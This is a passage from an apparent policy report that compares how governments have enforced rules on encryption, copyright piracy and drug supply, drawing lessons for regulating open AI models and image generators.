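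Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge held that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. The appeal court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Companies could now export most retail products with keys of any length after one review, and anyone could post free source code after notifying the government.

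*Bernstein v. United States* therefore left no binding appeals court ruling, and it is hard to say how much it contributed to the change, because software companies were also losing foreign customers and online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere. The case is also an uncertain guide to AI models, because a court might not treat model weights like source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights.

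The limits delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for most of a decade. During those years, intelligence agencies probably read messages they could not otherwise have read. They haven't published any figures, so outsiders can't weigh that benefit against the harm to everyone else.

### Weak ciphers that outlived the rule

Some of that harm appeared fifteen years after the rules changed. American websites had supported weak "export-grade" encryption alongside strong encryption so that foreign browsers could connect, and many administrators never turned off the weak kind.

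In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could trick both into using a 512-bit export-grade key. This type of key needs far more bits than Netscape's to be equally strong. Breaking a 512-bit key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

David Adrian and colleagues described a similar flaw, Logjam, two months later. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites. After a week of preparatory calculation, they could break individual connections in about a minute.

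The export rules were only part of the cause. FREAK also depended on mistakes in browsers, and administrators could have removed the old ciphers years earlier. Nobody knows how often criminals used either flaw. Still, a rule meant to help American agencies read foreign messages left Americans' connections open to attack long after the government dropped it.

### Britain's order to Apple

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the British government give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to much of what people store on its iCloud service on users' own devices, so Apple can't open that data for investigators even when it receives a valid warrant.

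In February 2025, after receiving a notice, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, says that Apple withdrew it entirely for British users and appears to have effectively complied by doing so. Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) instead refers to a restriction on new users. Users elsewhere could still turn the feature on in late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

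Anyone in Britain could see that the feature had gone, but for almost two years the government would not confirm that it had ordered anything. The dispute took several turns in the meantime, which the tribunal judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) set out in their judgment of November 19:

- In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a way into Americans' data.
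- In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September.
- The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

The judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin reports that they found adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they couldn't learn elsewhere. They have not decided whether the notice was lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

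The government argues that a judge can authorise police to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that online data should be no different. The comparison holds for an individual suspect. But a warrant to search one house doesn't make the neighbours less secure, whereas Apple's withdrawal of the encryption feature took protection away from everyone in the country who wanted it.

How much the police gained is unknown, because the contents of the notice are still secret. A careful criminal can encrypt files before uploading them to Apple. But technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a 2018 essay that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew the authorities had access to one. The officials may be right about many criminals, since people still store previously identified abuse images with Google and Microsoft, although both companies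 are known to check for them.

### Europe's plan to scan messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law on detecting child sexual abuse material. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the draft also covered end-to-end encrypted messages, through client-side scanning. With this method, software on the phone checks a picture or message before encrypting it. It can compare the picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, or use an AI classifier to look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. If it finds something, the phone reports it. The encryption still works, but the message is no longer private between sender and recipient.

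The European Parliament rejected mandatory scanning of encrypted messages, and so did the member states after years of negotiation. Voluntary scanning by companies is still in dispute. A temporary law permitting it expired on April 3, 2026, and a new one followed in July that runs until April 2028. The new law excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. France consented to the new law so that companies could start sending alerts again, but in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) it expressed "serious concern" about the exclusion.

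Negotiators hoped to agree on permanent rules on December 8. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the Parliament wants searches to target specific users, require a judge's approval and cover only known images, while at least nine countries want companies to be able to look for new images and grooming as well. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent rules too. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption. The German Bar Association fears that this would let companies introduce client-side scanning voluntarily.

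### How many false alarms?

Suppose a messaging app carries ten billion messages a day, and a classifier meant to detect abuse material wrongly flags 0.1% of the messages that contain none. That produces ten million false alarms a day. If one message in a million contains abuse material, there are 10,000 such messages a day, and a classifier that catches 90% of them finds 9,000. Reviewers would see about 1,100 false alarms for each correct flag. At a minute per message, checking every flagged message would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days.

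These numbers are invented, but researchers expect real systems to have the same problem. *'Danger to Democracy'*, by the campaigner and former member of the European Parliament Breyer, quotes an open letter from September 2025 that says detectors would have "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates" among hundreds of millions of users. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed another letter against the plans this December.

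The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* replies that critics made the same claim about PhotoDNA, a program that matches known images, but "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". It also asks how the scientists can estimate millions of daily errors while complaining that no open evaluation exists.

Both sides have a point, because they are partly talking about different tools. Matching known images is much more accurate than recognising new ones. If matching wrongly flagged one message in ten billion, the app in the example would have one false alarm a day. The scientists' argument is strong against classifiers for new images and grooming, but rather weak against matching.

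A system can also wait for several matches before it reports anyone. Apple announced such a design for iCloud photographs in 2021, with a threshold of about 30 matches. Thirty independent errors on one account would be extremely unlikely, but errors can be related, as when a parent takes dozens of similar bath-time pictures. A threshold would also miss someone who sends a single image. Within weeks of the announcement, programmers had produced unrelated images with matching fingerprints, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

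Even if the scanning software is accurate, the other objections remain. Once it is on every phone, a government could add fingerprints of political leaflets to the list. And people who trade abuse images can first encrypt them with a separate program so that the phone's scanner can't recognise them.

### The case from police and child-protection bodies

Child-protection groups point to what happened when Facebook suspended voluntary scanning for child abuse in Europe in December 2020, because a change in EU privacy law had made it legally doubtful. Over the next 18 weeks, the American clearing house for abuse reports received 58% fewer reports concerning the EU. The number of reports doesn't measure how many children are abused, and many reports lead nowhere. But there is no reason to think that abuse fell by half that winter, so police were probably no longer hearing about a lot of it.

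Before the next gap opened, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned of consequences "from day one" and asked for a permanent law allowing voluntary detection. In a joint declaration in April 2024, European police chiefs had made the broader argument that a company that can't see its users' messages can't report a crime or give police the contents when a court orders it to. They said companies should design their services to allow both.

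The Anderegg case supports them, because end-to-end encryption would have hidden the Instagram message from Meta, which reported it, unless the recipient had complained. A company's design decision can thus make observable conduct private.

### Going after the criminals' own networks

Police have had some of their largest successes against encrypted communication without weakening encryption for the general public. From about 2016, several companies sold modified phones to customers who were largely criminals, often charging more than €1,000 for six months of service.

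| Network | How police got in | Size | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | French and Dutch police put malware on the phones in 2020 | About 60,000 users | 6,558 arrests worldwide by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | Belgian, Dutch and French police intercepted and decoded messages until March 2021 | About 70,000 users | Many prosecutions, including a Brussels trial of more than 120 people |
| ANOM | The FBI secretly ran the service, with help from Australian police | About 12,000 devices | More than 800 arrests by June 2021 |

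The police operation against EncroChat alone led to about one arrest for every nine users. The phones' main attraction was that ordinary people didn't use them, but this also made the networks easy to identify, as did their servers, resellers and paying customers. When police closed Sky ECC, its users needed a new supplier, and some moved to ANOM, which police secretly ran. The number of active ANOM users rose from about 3,000 to 9,000 within three months.

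These operations are good evidence for concentrating on visible suppliers, but weaker evidence for imposing legal duties on them, because the police hacked or ran the networks and did not rely on companies like EncroChat to file reports. The method also doesn't transfer to WhatsApp or Signal, where hacking every phone would expose mostly innocent people. Defendants in several countries have challenged the evidence, arguing that police collected everyone's messages before they suspected anyone in particular.

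### Feasibility and respect for law

It is fairly clear from the record that governments can change what a large company offers, sometimes within weeks, but have not been able to keep a published program away from people who want it. This only partly supports the effectiveness claim, because Clipper and the export rules both applied to visible companies and still did little to stop determined users.

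There is very little evidence on how the encryption export rules affected the law's legitimacy. Nobody surveyed Americans before and after the rules to see whether they respected the law less. The closest thing to evidence is the conduct of people who publicly broke or mocked the rules, for example by printing encryption code on T-shirts. They were mostly programmers who had opposed the rules from the beginning, so their conduct doesn't show that weak enforcement caused their contempt.

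Much of the anger was also about measures that governments could enforce. People objected to Clipper, the order to Apple and message scanning because they feared surveillance and weaker security. In Apple's case, secrecy made matters worse. Jeremy Fleming, a former director of GCHQ, said in 2025 that intelligence agencies needed to be more open to protect their "license to operate". A duty on a visible company can evidently also reduce trust in a government, particularly when the government won't admit that the duty exists.

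## What did copyright enforcement show about users and intermediaries?

Researchers have many measurements of what people did before and after a copyright rule changed, but few from the encryption disputes. The copyright data exist because record and film companies track their sales closely, and because governments have acted against users as well as the businesses that serve them.

File sharing was less private than running an AI model at home is. On a peer-to-peer network, users' computers send files directly to one another, so anyone who joins can see the internet address of a computer that is offering a song. Someone running an image model on a laptop exposes no such information, so rules against home users of AI would probably work less well than rules against file sharers did.

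### Lawsuits against American users

In September 2003 American record companies began suing individuals. Their investigators collected the IP addresses of computers offering songs, and courts made internet providers reveal the customers' names. By the time the companies stopped bringing new cases in 2008, they had pursued about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars.

Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked over 2,000 file sharers through the first threats and lawsuits. They reported in 2006 that most heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered by more than 90%. Lighter sharers cut back less, and plenty of music remained available. The study counted files on offer, so it doesn't show whether people who shared less also downloaded less.

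The risk to any one person was small. If 20 million Americans shared files in those five years, about one in 570 faced a claim, and with a $4,000 settlement the expected penalty was $7. A few people lost far more, which made enforcement close to the lottery Becker had worried about. Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota refused to settle, and in 2009 a jury ordered her to pay $1.92 million for 24 songs. After years of appeals, she owed $222,000.

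### France's warnings

France tried a milder approach with a 2009 law known as HADOPI, after the agency it created. The agency would send a warning by email, then another by registered letter. After a third violation within a year, it could refer the case to a judge, who could suspend the person's internet access for up to a month. The agency monitored only peer-to-peer networks.

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared the four largest record companies' weekly iTunes sales in France with their sales in five other European countries from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales rose 22–25% above the level predicted by the trend in the other countries. The rise began in spring 2009, when parliament was debating the graduated response law and internet searches for its name jumped, and it lasted to the end of the data. The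 agency enforcing the law sent its first warnings only in September 2010, and nobody had received a penalty by May 2011. If people were responding to the law, they must have been responding to publicity about it.

The pattern across types of music supports that reading. Sales rose by an estimated 30% for rap and hip-hop, which French people pirated most, and by 7% for a group of rarely pirated genres including classical and jazz. But these estimates were too imprecise to rule out an equal rise in every genre. The extra iTunes revenue was about €13.8 million a year, while the agency reportedly cost about €12 million to run. That comparison leaves out films, other music shops and the harm of the intrusion. The record industry's international federation paid Danaher to present the results to it. Danaher, Smith and Telang later complained that people had interpreted the finding in ways they never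 intended.

By contrast, *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) found no significant deterrent effect, using a survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. The researchers asked people how likely the agency was to catch someone who downloaded illegally, and whether they did so themselves. Experience of piracy can change a person's idea of the risk, so simply comparing the answers might confuse cause and effect. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that about 12% of respondents wrongly believed the agency also monitored people who swapped files on memory sticks, and that these respondents put the risk of detection higher.

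That result is weaker than it sounds, because the survey is compatible with both no deterrence and quite a lot. Before the correction, people who estimated the risk to be ten percentage points higher were about one point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. After it, the estimated difference grew to about five points, but the margin of error also grew and included zero.

Arnold and colleagues think that information about legal shops, rather than fear, raised iTunes sales. But the agency's educational work began in mid-2010, over a year after sales started to rise, so it can't explain why the rise began. The two studies also cover different periods and measure different things. Publicity may have frightened people in 2009, and by 2012 they may have noticed how rarely anyone faced legal action. The agency sent about 2.4 million first warnings in its early years, but only 54 cases had led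 to legal action by December 2013, or about one in 44,000.

The survey also found signs that well-informed people, those with many friends who pirated, were replacing peer-to-peer networks with direct-download sites and newsgroups, which the agency did not monitor. Arnold and colleagues found no such switching in the sample as a whole. Misunderstanding of the law may have limited switching, since 68% of respondents wrongly thought that the agency monitored direct downloads.

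### Sweden's six months

On April 1, 2009, Sweden gave copyright owners the right to seek the names behind internet addresses. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden after the change with Norway and Finland. Over the first six months, Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36%. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. TorrentFreak (2014), a file-sharing news site, reports that only the increase in digital sales lasted. Courts had dealt with only a handful of file sharers in the first few years.

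Traffic is a rough measure of piracy because it includes lawful downloads. On April 17 a Stockholm court also complicated the comparison by convicting four men behind The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site then among the world's best-known sources of pirated files. The verdict may have prolonged the decline in traffic but didn't start it, since traffic had already fallen on the day the law took effect.

Sweden's experience fits the research on deterrence described earlier. The law seems to have made people think they were more likely to be caught, until they saw how few cases reached court. A new ban on making certain images at home could have a similar early effect, and a government that evaluated it after six months might think it had worked.

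### Closing the sites

Enforcement against intermediaries often meant shutting a site down. In January 2012 American authorities closed Megaupload, a file-storage site that held over 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. Danaher and Smith compared 12 countries with different levels of Megaupload use and estimated that the closure raised two film studios' digital revenues by 6.5–8.5% over the next 18 weeks. Christian Peukert and colleagues found that box-office revenues rose for big films but fell for small ones, which had probably benefited when pirates recommended them to friends.

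The closure of Megaupload also alarmed its competitors. Within days, two of them, Filesonic and Fileserve, stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, *Catch Me if You Can*, 2018). But new storage sites then opened at a faster rate than before.

Aguiar and colleagues studied kino.to, which had about 79% of the German market for unlicensed video streaming until police closed it on June 8, 2011. They had a record of every web page visited that year by 5,000 people in Germany and 15,000 people in France, Italy and Britain. People who had used kino.to reduced their visits to pirate sites by 27%. Visits fell by 4.5% across the whole German sample.

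Even this smaller effect was strongest in the first five weeks. A replacement, kinoX.to, opened after four weeks and immediately took a fifth of the market. By the eighth week, the market was split about equally three ways, between kinoX.to, an older rival and a collection of smaller sites, so closing one more site would have achieved less than closing kino.to had. Aguiar and colleagues found little sign that kino.to's former users turned to cinemas, DVDs or legal streaming.

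News coverage of kino.to's closure increased visits to pirate sites by about 35% among Germans who read it and had never used kino.to. The increase came mainly from those whose articles named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Only 100 people in the sample fitted this description, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but it gives regulators a fairly clear reason not to name other sites or suggest that users face no legal risk when they announce the closure of a "nudify" site.

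The Megaupload and kino.to shutdowns probably had different results because Megaupload stored the films, while kino.to listed links to films mostly stored on other companies' machines. Closing kino.to removed its catalogue of links but left the films in place, so a competitor could easily rebuild the catalogue. A model repository is more like Megaupload because its staff can delete the files it hosts.

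### Blocking one site or many

Many pirate sites operate from countries where the police won't close them. British courts have therefore ordered internet providers to stop connecting customers to listed sites. The six providers under these orders had 98% of the market.

In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three waves of blocking. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, and followed both groups for three months after each wave. For the 2014 wave they had data on 24,620 individuals, but for the earlier waves only averages for ten groups of users.

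| Date | Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to services that get round blocks | Visits to paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1, The Pirate Bay | Up | Up | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Down for storage sites, no fall for peer-to-peer sites | Up | Up 8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Down | No clear change | Up 7–12% |

The blocks cut visits to the listed sites by about 80–95% in every wave. What users did next depended on whether they already knew another site. Those who lost only The Pirate Bay could move to another familiar site, but those who lost 19 or 53 sites had to search among unfamiliar ones that might carry viruses. Danaher and colleagues doubt that fear of enforcement explains the change in behavior, because fear should also have reduced peer-to-peer use in 2013, which did not fall.

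The waves differed in the legal alternatives available as well as in the number of sites. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, so someone who lost The Pirate Bay that May had fewer legal services to turn to than someone who lost a site in 2014. The gains of 7–12% were also small in absolute terms, amounting to one extra visit to a legal streaming site per affected person every four to six months.

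The Motion Picture Association gives money to the research programme that produced the study. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher says the arrangement guarantees him the right to publish whatever he finds. The unwelcome result for 2012 lends some support to his claim.

None of these results shows that acting against intermediaries raises legal sales more than acting against users. Music sales rose 22–36% after the French and Swedish laws, at least for a while. Those percentages aren't directly comparable with streaming visits or film revenues, but they give some reason to doubt that acting against intermediaries is more effective. The advantage of the British blocks was mainly practical, since six companies could apply them to nearly everyone without the thousands of claims against households that had made the American campaign so unpopular.

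### Cutting off payment

Sellers can replace a blocked website in minutes, but many also need a bank to receive customers' payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the business behind junk email for medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, followed the links and placed more than 100 test orders to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied.

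Banking was a much better chokepoint than web addresses. A new web address costs a few dollars, while a new account for taking card payments can require weeks of checks and a large deposit, and few banks wanted such customers.

A follow-up study by Damon McCoy and colleagues, *Priceless* (2012), covers two years of attempts to stop counterfeit sellers by cutting off their card payments. A company whose products were being counterfeited would place a test order, identify the seller's bank from the card payment and complain to Visa or MasterCard. The card network then pressed the bank to close the account. Some sellers of counterfeit software shut down or dropped the complaining company's brand. Others moved to new banks and began screening customers to keep out test buyers. Companies had to keep up the pressure, but each round cost the seller far more than losing a web address would have.

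Civitai's loss of its card processor in 2025 was a similar case. It shows that cutting off payments can work against businesses that host AI models, though it can't stop people who give models away or make images for their own use. Payment companies can also cut off lawful activity without going to court. In December 2010 Visa and MasterCard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of anything.

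### Cox v. Sony

Internet providers are harder to treat as intermediaries in wrongdoing because they carry all their customers' traffic. Music companies nevertheless sued Cox Communications, an American provider, relying on more than 163,000 notices of infringement by its customers. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online to preserve its revenue while disconnecting people who didn't pay, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). In 2013 and 2014, Cox disconnected 32 customers for infringement and more than 600,000 for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works.

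The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that, under the ruling, a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored for it. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged piracy. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that a provider is no longer liable merely for continuing to serve known infringers.

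Cox could match an IP address to an account and disconnect it, so it could both see and stop the infringement. The ruling removes much of Cox's legal reason to act. Since 1998, American law has shielded internet providers from copyright damages if they have a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers, but a provider that wouldn't be liable anyway has little need for that protection.

The effect may extend to websites that host files. In the 2024 experiment on X described earlier, nude images seem to have been removed because of the threat of copyright liability. A site that knowingly left an infringing picture online then ran a serious risk of contributory liability. That risk now looks smaller, although a site can still be liable on other grounds, such as profiting directly from infringement it has the power to stop.

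There are good reasons not to make internet providers disconnect accused infringers. A notice identifies an IP address, not a person, and one account may serve a family, a student hall or a hospital, so disconnecting it punishes everyone who uses it based on an accusation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), her separate opinion would have kept broader forms of liability for helping someone else infringe.

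The decision concerns what courts may read into existing copyright law. Congress can still write a specific duty, as it did in the Take It Down Act. British courts can tell an internet provider what to block without finding that the provider did anything wrong. A legislature that wants AI repositories or hosts to act would do better to say exactly what they must do, because it can't safely assume that knowledge of misuse will make them liable.

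### The arrival of cheap legal services

Piracy may have declined mainly because paying became easier. *The Decline of Online Piracy* (Quintais and Poort, 2019) draws on surveys of nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries and concludes that affordable legal services, not enforcement, reduced infringement.

Dutch music piracy fell from 35% to 23% between 2008 and 2012, according to figures that Aguiar and colleagues cite, while video piracy rose from 11% to 18%. The same copyright law covered both. People thought that legal music services offered better availability and prices than legal video services did, which would explain the difference. In the United States, piracy of NBC's programmes increased after the television network withdrew them from iTunes in late 2007, but their DVD sales on Amazon did not.

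Cheap services explain the long decline in piracy better than the sudden changes. Spotify opened in Sweden, Norway and Finland in October 2008, so it can't easily explain why Swedish music sales jumped relative to those in the other two countries six months later. Offering a legal service isn't enough either. Research by Miguel Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggests that film companies would have to offer films much earlier and more cheaply than they did to win over pirates.

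Enforcement and legal streaming services probably helped each other. When Germany closed kino.to in 2011, German viewers couldn't yet subscribe to Netflix, and they went to other pirate sites. The later British blocks sent some viewers to legal services, which had become widely available by then. This suggests that restricting an unsafe open AI model would work better if people had a convenient and affordable lawful alternative. Such an alternative wouldn't help with the student in the earlier example, because no business can lawfully sell sexual images of a classmate who hasn't consented.

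### What users thought of the law

Måns Svensson and Stefan Larsson surveyed Swedes aged 15 to 25 shortly before the 2009 law and again about six months after it took effect, with roughly 1,000 people in each survey. They asked about file sharing and how much pressure people felt from friends, family and others not to do it. After the law, fewer people reported sharing files, but they felt hardly any more social pressure against it.

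In *Copyright Backlash* (2011), Ben Depoorter, Alain Van Hiel and Sven Vanneste tested experimentally how people react to different levels of enforcement. Severe enforcement could discourage downloading, but it also made frequent downloaders more hostile to copyright. If that happens outside an experiment, people may infringe more than before once enforcement eases. However, the participants were responding to imagined enforcement rather than real lawsuits.

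Swedish voters gave a real-world sign of backlash. In June 2009, two months after the new law and the Pirate Bay verdict, the Pirate Party won 7.1% of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament. Its supporters were also angry about government surveillance, so copyright alone doesn't explain the result.

The experiments and the election both concern anger at enforcement that people could see and thought excessive, whereas the legitimacy claim concerns rules that nobody can enforce. The Swedish surveys come closer to testing that claim, because few file sharers faced any consequences. They show no loss of respect for copyright over those months, but respect was already low when they began. Svensson and Larsson started surveying ten years after Napster, the first hugely popular music-sharing program, had made copying free and easy. By then nobody could tell whether a decade of weak enforcement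 had eroded young Swedes' respect for copyright or whether they had never had much.

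## What did drug enforcement show about suppliers and users?

American support for banning alcohol was strong at the start, whereas young Swedes may never have had much respect for copyright. Forty-six of the 48 states ratified the constitutional amendment behind Prohibition, which took effect in January 1920. The country repealed the amendment in December 1933.

The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. People could keep what they had bought before the ban and serve it to guests at home. Prohibition is a difficult example for anyone who would regulate suppliers and leave private conduct alone, because it did roughly that and still lost public support.

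### How much less Americans drank

There are no sales figures for illegal alcohol, so economists estimate drinking during Prohibition from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. Consumption hardly changed immediately after repeal, which suggests that the ban was no longer reducing it much, although the Depression had left many people with less to spend on drink.

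Later studies found that Prohibition had a smaller effect. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the effect was modest and that the ban might even have increased drinking. Miron offers three possible explanations: drinkers cared little about price, the ban made alcohol more attractive, or prices rose little because illegal sellers avoided taxes and regulations. The data give some support to the last. Dills and Miron later estimated that constitutional prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, by about 10–20%.

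These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Miron and Zwiebel's figures compare drinking before and after 1920, while the later estimates are meant to separate Prohibition's effect from those of other changes. Cirrhosis deaths, for example, were already falling before 1920, perhaps partly because of earlier federal restrictions. They also fall soon after people stop drinking but can take years or decades to rise when people start again, so the death rate may not reflect all of the rebound in drinking in the 1920s.

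### What the ban did to the suppliers

Before Prohibition, brewers and saloons had addresses, licences and tax records. The ban shifted much of the market to smugglers, hidden distilleries and illegal bars, which were harder for authorities to observe. After repeal, states could again license sellers and threaten to revoke their licences.

Prohibition is therefore better evidence against banning a product that millions of people want than against regulating the companies that sell it. If a rule requires a model repository to check uploads, the repository can stay open and regulators can still contact its staff. A ban on all open-weight models could send users to file-sharing networks, which have no staff for regulators to contact.

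It is harder to say why the public turned against the law. Enforcement was patchy but also harsh. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for a first illegal sale from six months to five years. Then the Depression made the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol very attractive. Weak enforcement doesn't fully explain repeal, but leaving home drinking alone clearly didn't prevent it.

### The chemicals in methamphetamine

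Governments can also regulate the ingredients of a drug. For years, illegal producers made much of America's methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are used in cold and allergy medicines. Lawful manufacturers and wholesalers with premises and accounts make and sell such chemicals, known as precursors. A federal law that took effect in 1989 required wholesalers to record their sales of listed chemicals and let investigators examine the records, much as a know-your-customer duty would require of cloud companies.

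In mid-1995 the government cut off a large source of precursors by acting against suppliers that were diverting them to illegal producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next. The recovery times below come from a 2025 review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*

| Measure | Change after the 1995 action | Recovery |
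|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

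Few of the measures in the copyright cases changed this much. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the action prevented as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that the shortage substantially reduced property or violent crime.

### When chemical controls worked

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions, mostly American and mostly concerning methamphetamine. They classed 14 interventions as effective and 23 as ineffective:

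| Target | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| A company diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

The perfect record for closing companies rests on only two cases, one American and one Mexican. The review also counts the 1995 American closure and a federal law from the same year as separate successes. Different studies attribute a drop in purity of 70 percentage points to the closure and 68 to the law, but these look very much like the same drop.

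Controls on pharmacies mostly affected small producers. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) found that state limits on over-the-counter medicines reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but found no change in methamphetamine consumption, prices or arrests. Having fewer laboratories still helps neighbours, because home laboratories can catch fire and leave toxic waste.

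Imports explain much of this. The review describes a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, who estimated that the state controls more than doubled the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States. Mexican producers' market share then rose from about 60% to 75–85% in the areas nearest the border. This shift to imports offset 62–83% of the price increase the controls would otherwise have caused.

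Producers also changed how they made methamphetamine. DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025) found an average purity of 95.5% in the seized samples its chemists profiled, higher than before the 1995 action. The main precursor was now phenyl-2-propanone, which producers can make from other chemicals without buying cold medicine. Americans who buy pseudoephedrine for congestion still have to show identification. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, judge that the controls were probably cost-effective at first but that producers' long-run adjustments weakened them.

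Effects on heroin and cocaine seem to have lasted longer. Giommoni and colleagues think this is because producers of those drugs have fewer substitute chemicals and can't relocate as easily. One study found that a 2006 American rule on sodium permanganate, a chemical used to process cocaine, doubled cocaine's price in the United States, and related studies found effects lasting at least seven years. That would be an extraordinary success for a rule on one chemical. Nearly all cocaine comes from South America, so other countries should have seen a similar shortage, and the reviewers want researchers to check whether they did.

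None of the studies in the review examined in any depth how strictly officials enforced the rules, so a legislature can't tell from them whether record-keeping alone disrupts a market or whether officials also have to read the records and close companies.

### Fentanyl

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is a more recent and much larger case. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, report that American deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate of fentanyl deaths had fallen by more than a third. The researchers combined American and Canadian government data with discussions on Reddit and concluded that the supply had probably been disrupted, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

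University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* goes further, calling restrictions on precursors the most likely reason for the shortage. The evidence for a shortage is better than the evidence for its cause. Canada's drug policies differ from America's, yet deaths fell there at about the same time, which suggests the two countries shared a supply problem. The similar timing doesn't show what Chinese officials did or which chemical producers they affected.

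The decline has lasted longer than many experts expected, although producers can still try other chemicals and methods. If precursor controls caused it, they saved tens of thousands of lives, which would be an excellent result even if the trade recovered after a few years.

### How police find drug users

Smoking marijuana at home with the curtains closed is nearly as hard to detect as running an AI model there. Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter estimated in 2001 that American marijuana users faced about a 3% chance of arrest for each year of use. If that risk is the same for every user in every year, the chance of being arrested at least once in ten years is about 26%.

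The risk of arrest for drug possession varies from person to person because police mostly find drugs where they are already looking. MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues (2008), in *Do Citizens Accurately Perceive Marijuana Sanction Risks?*, note that public smoking has always been an important source of possession arrests. Some possession cases also begin with a more serious charge, such as dealing, that is reduced in a plea bargain. People who can smoke in private and have no other trouble with the police run a much lower risk.

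The consequences of an arrest can also be worse than the official penalty. In three Maryland counties, a third of people arrested for marijuana possession spent time in jail before trial, though almost none received a jail sentence.

### Whether people know the penalty

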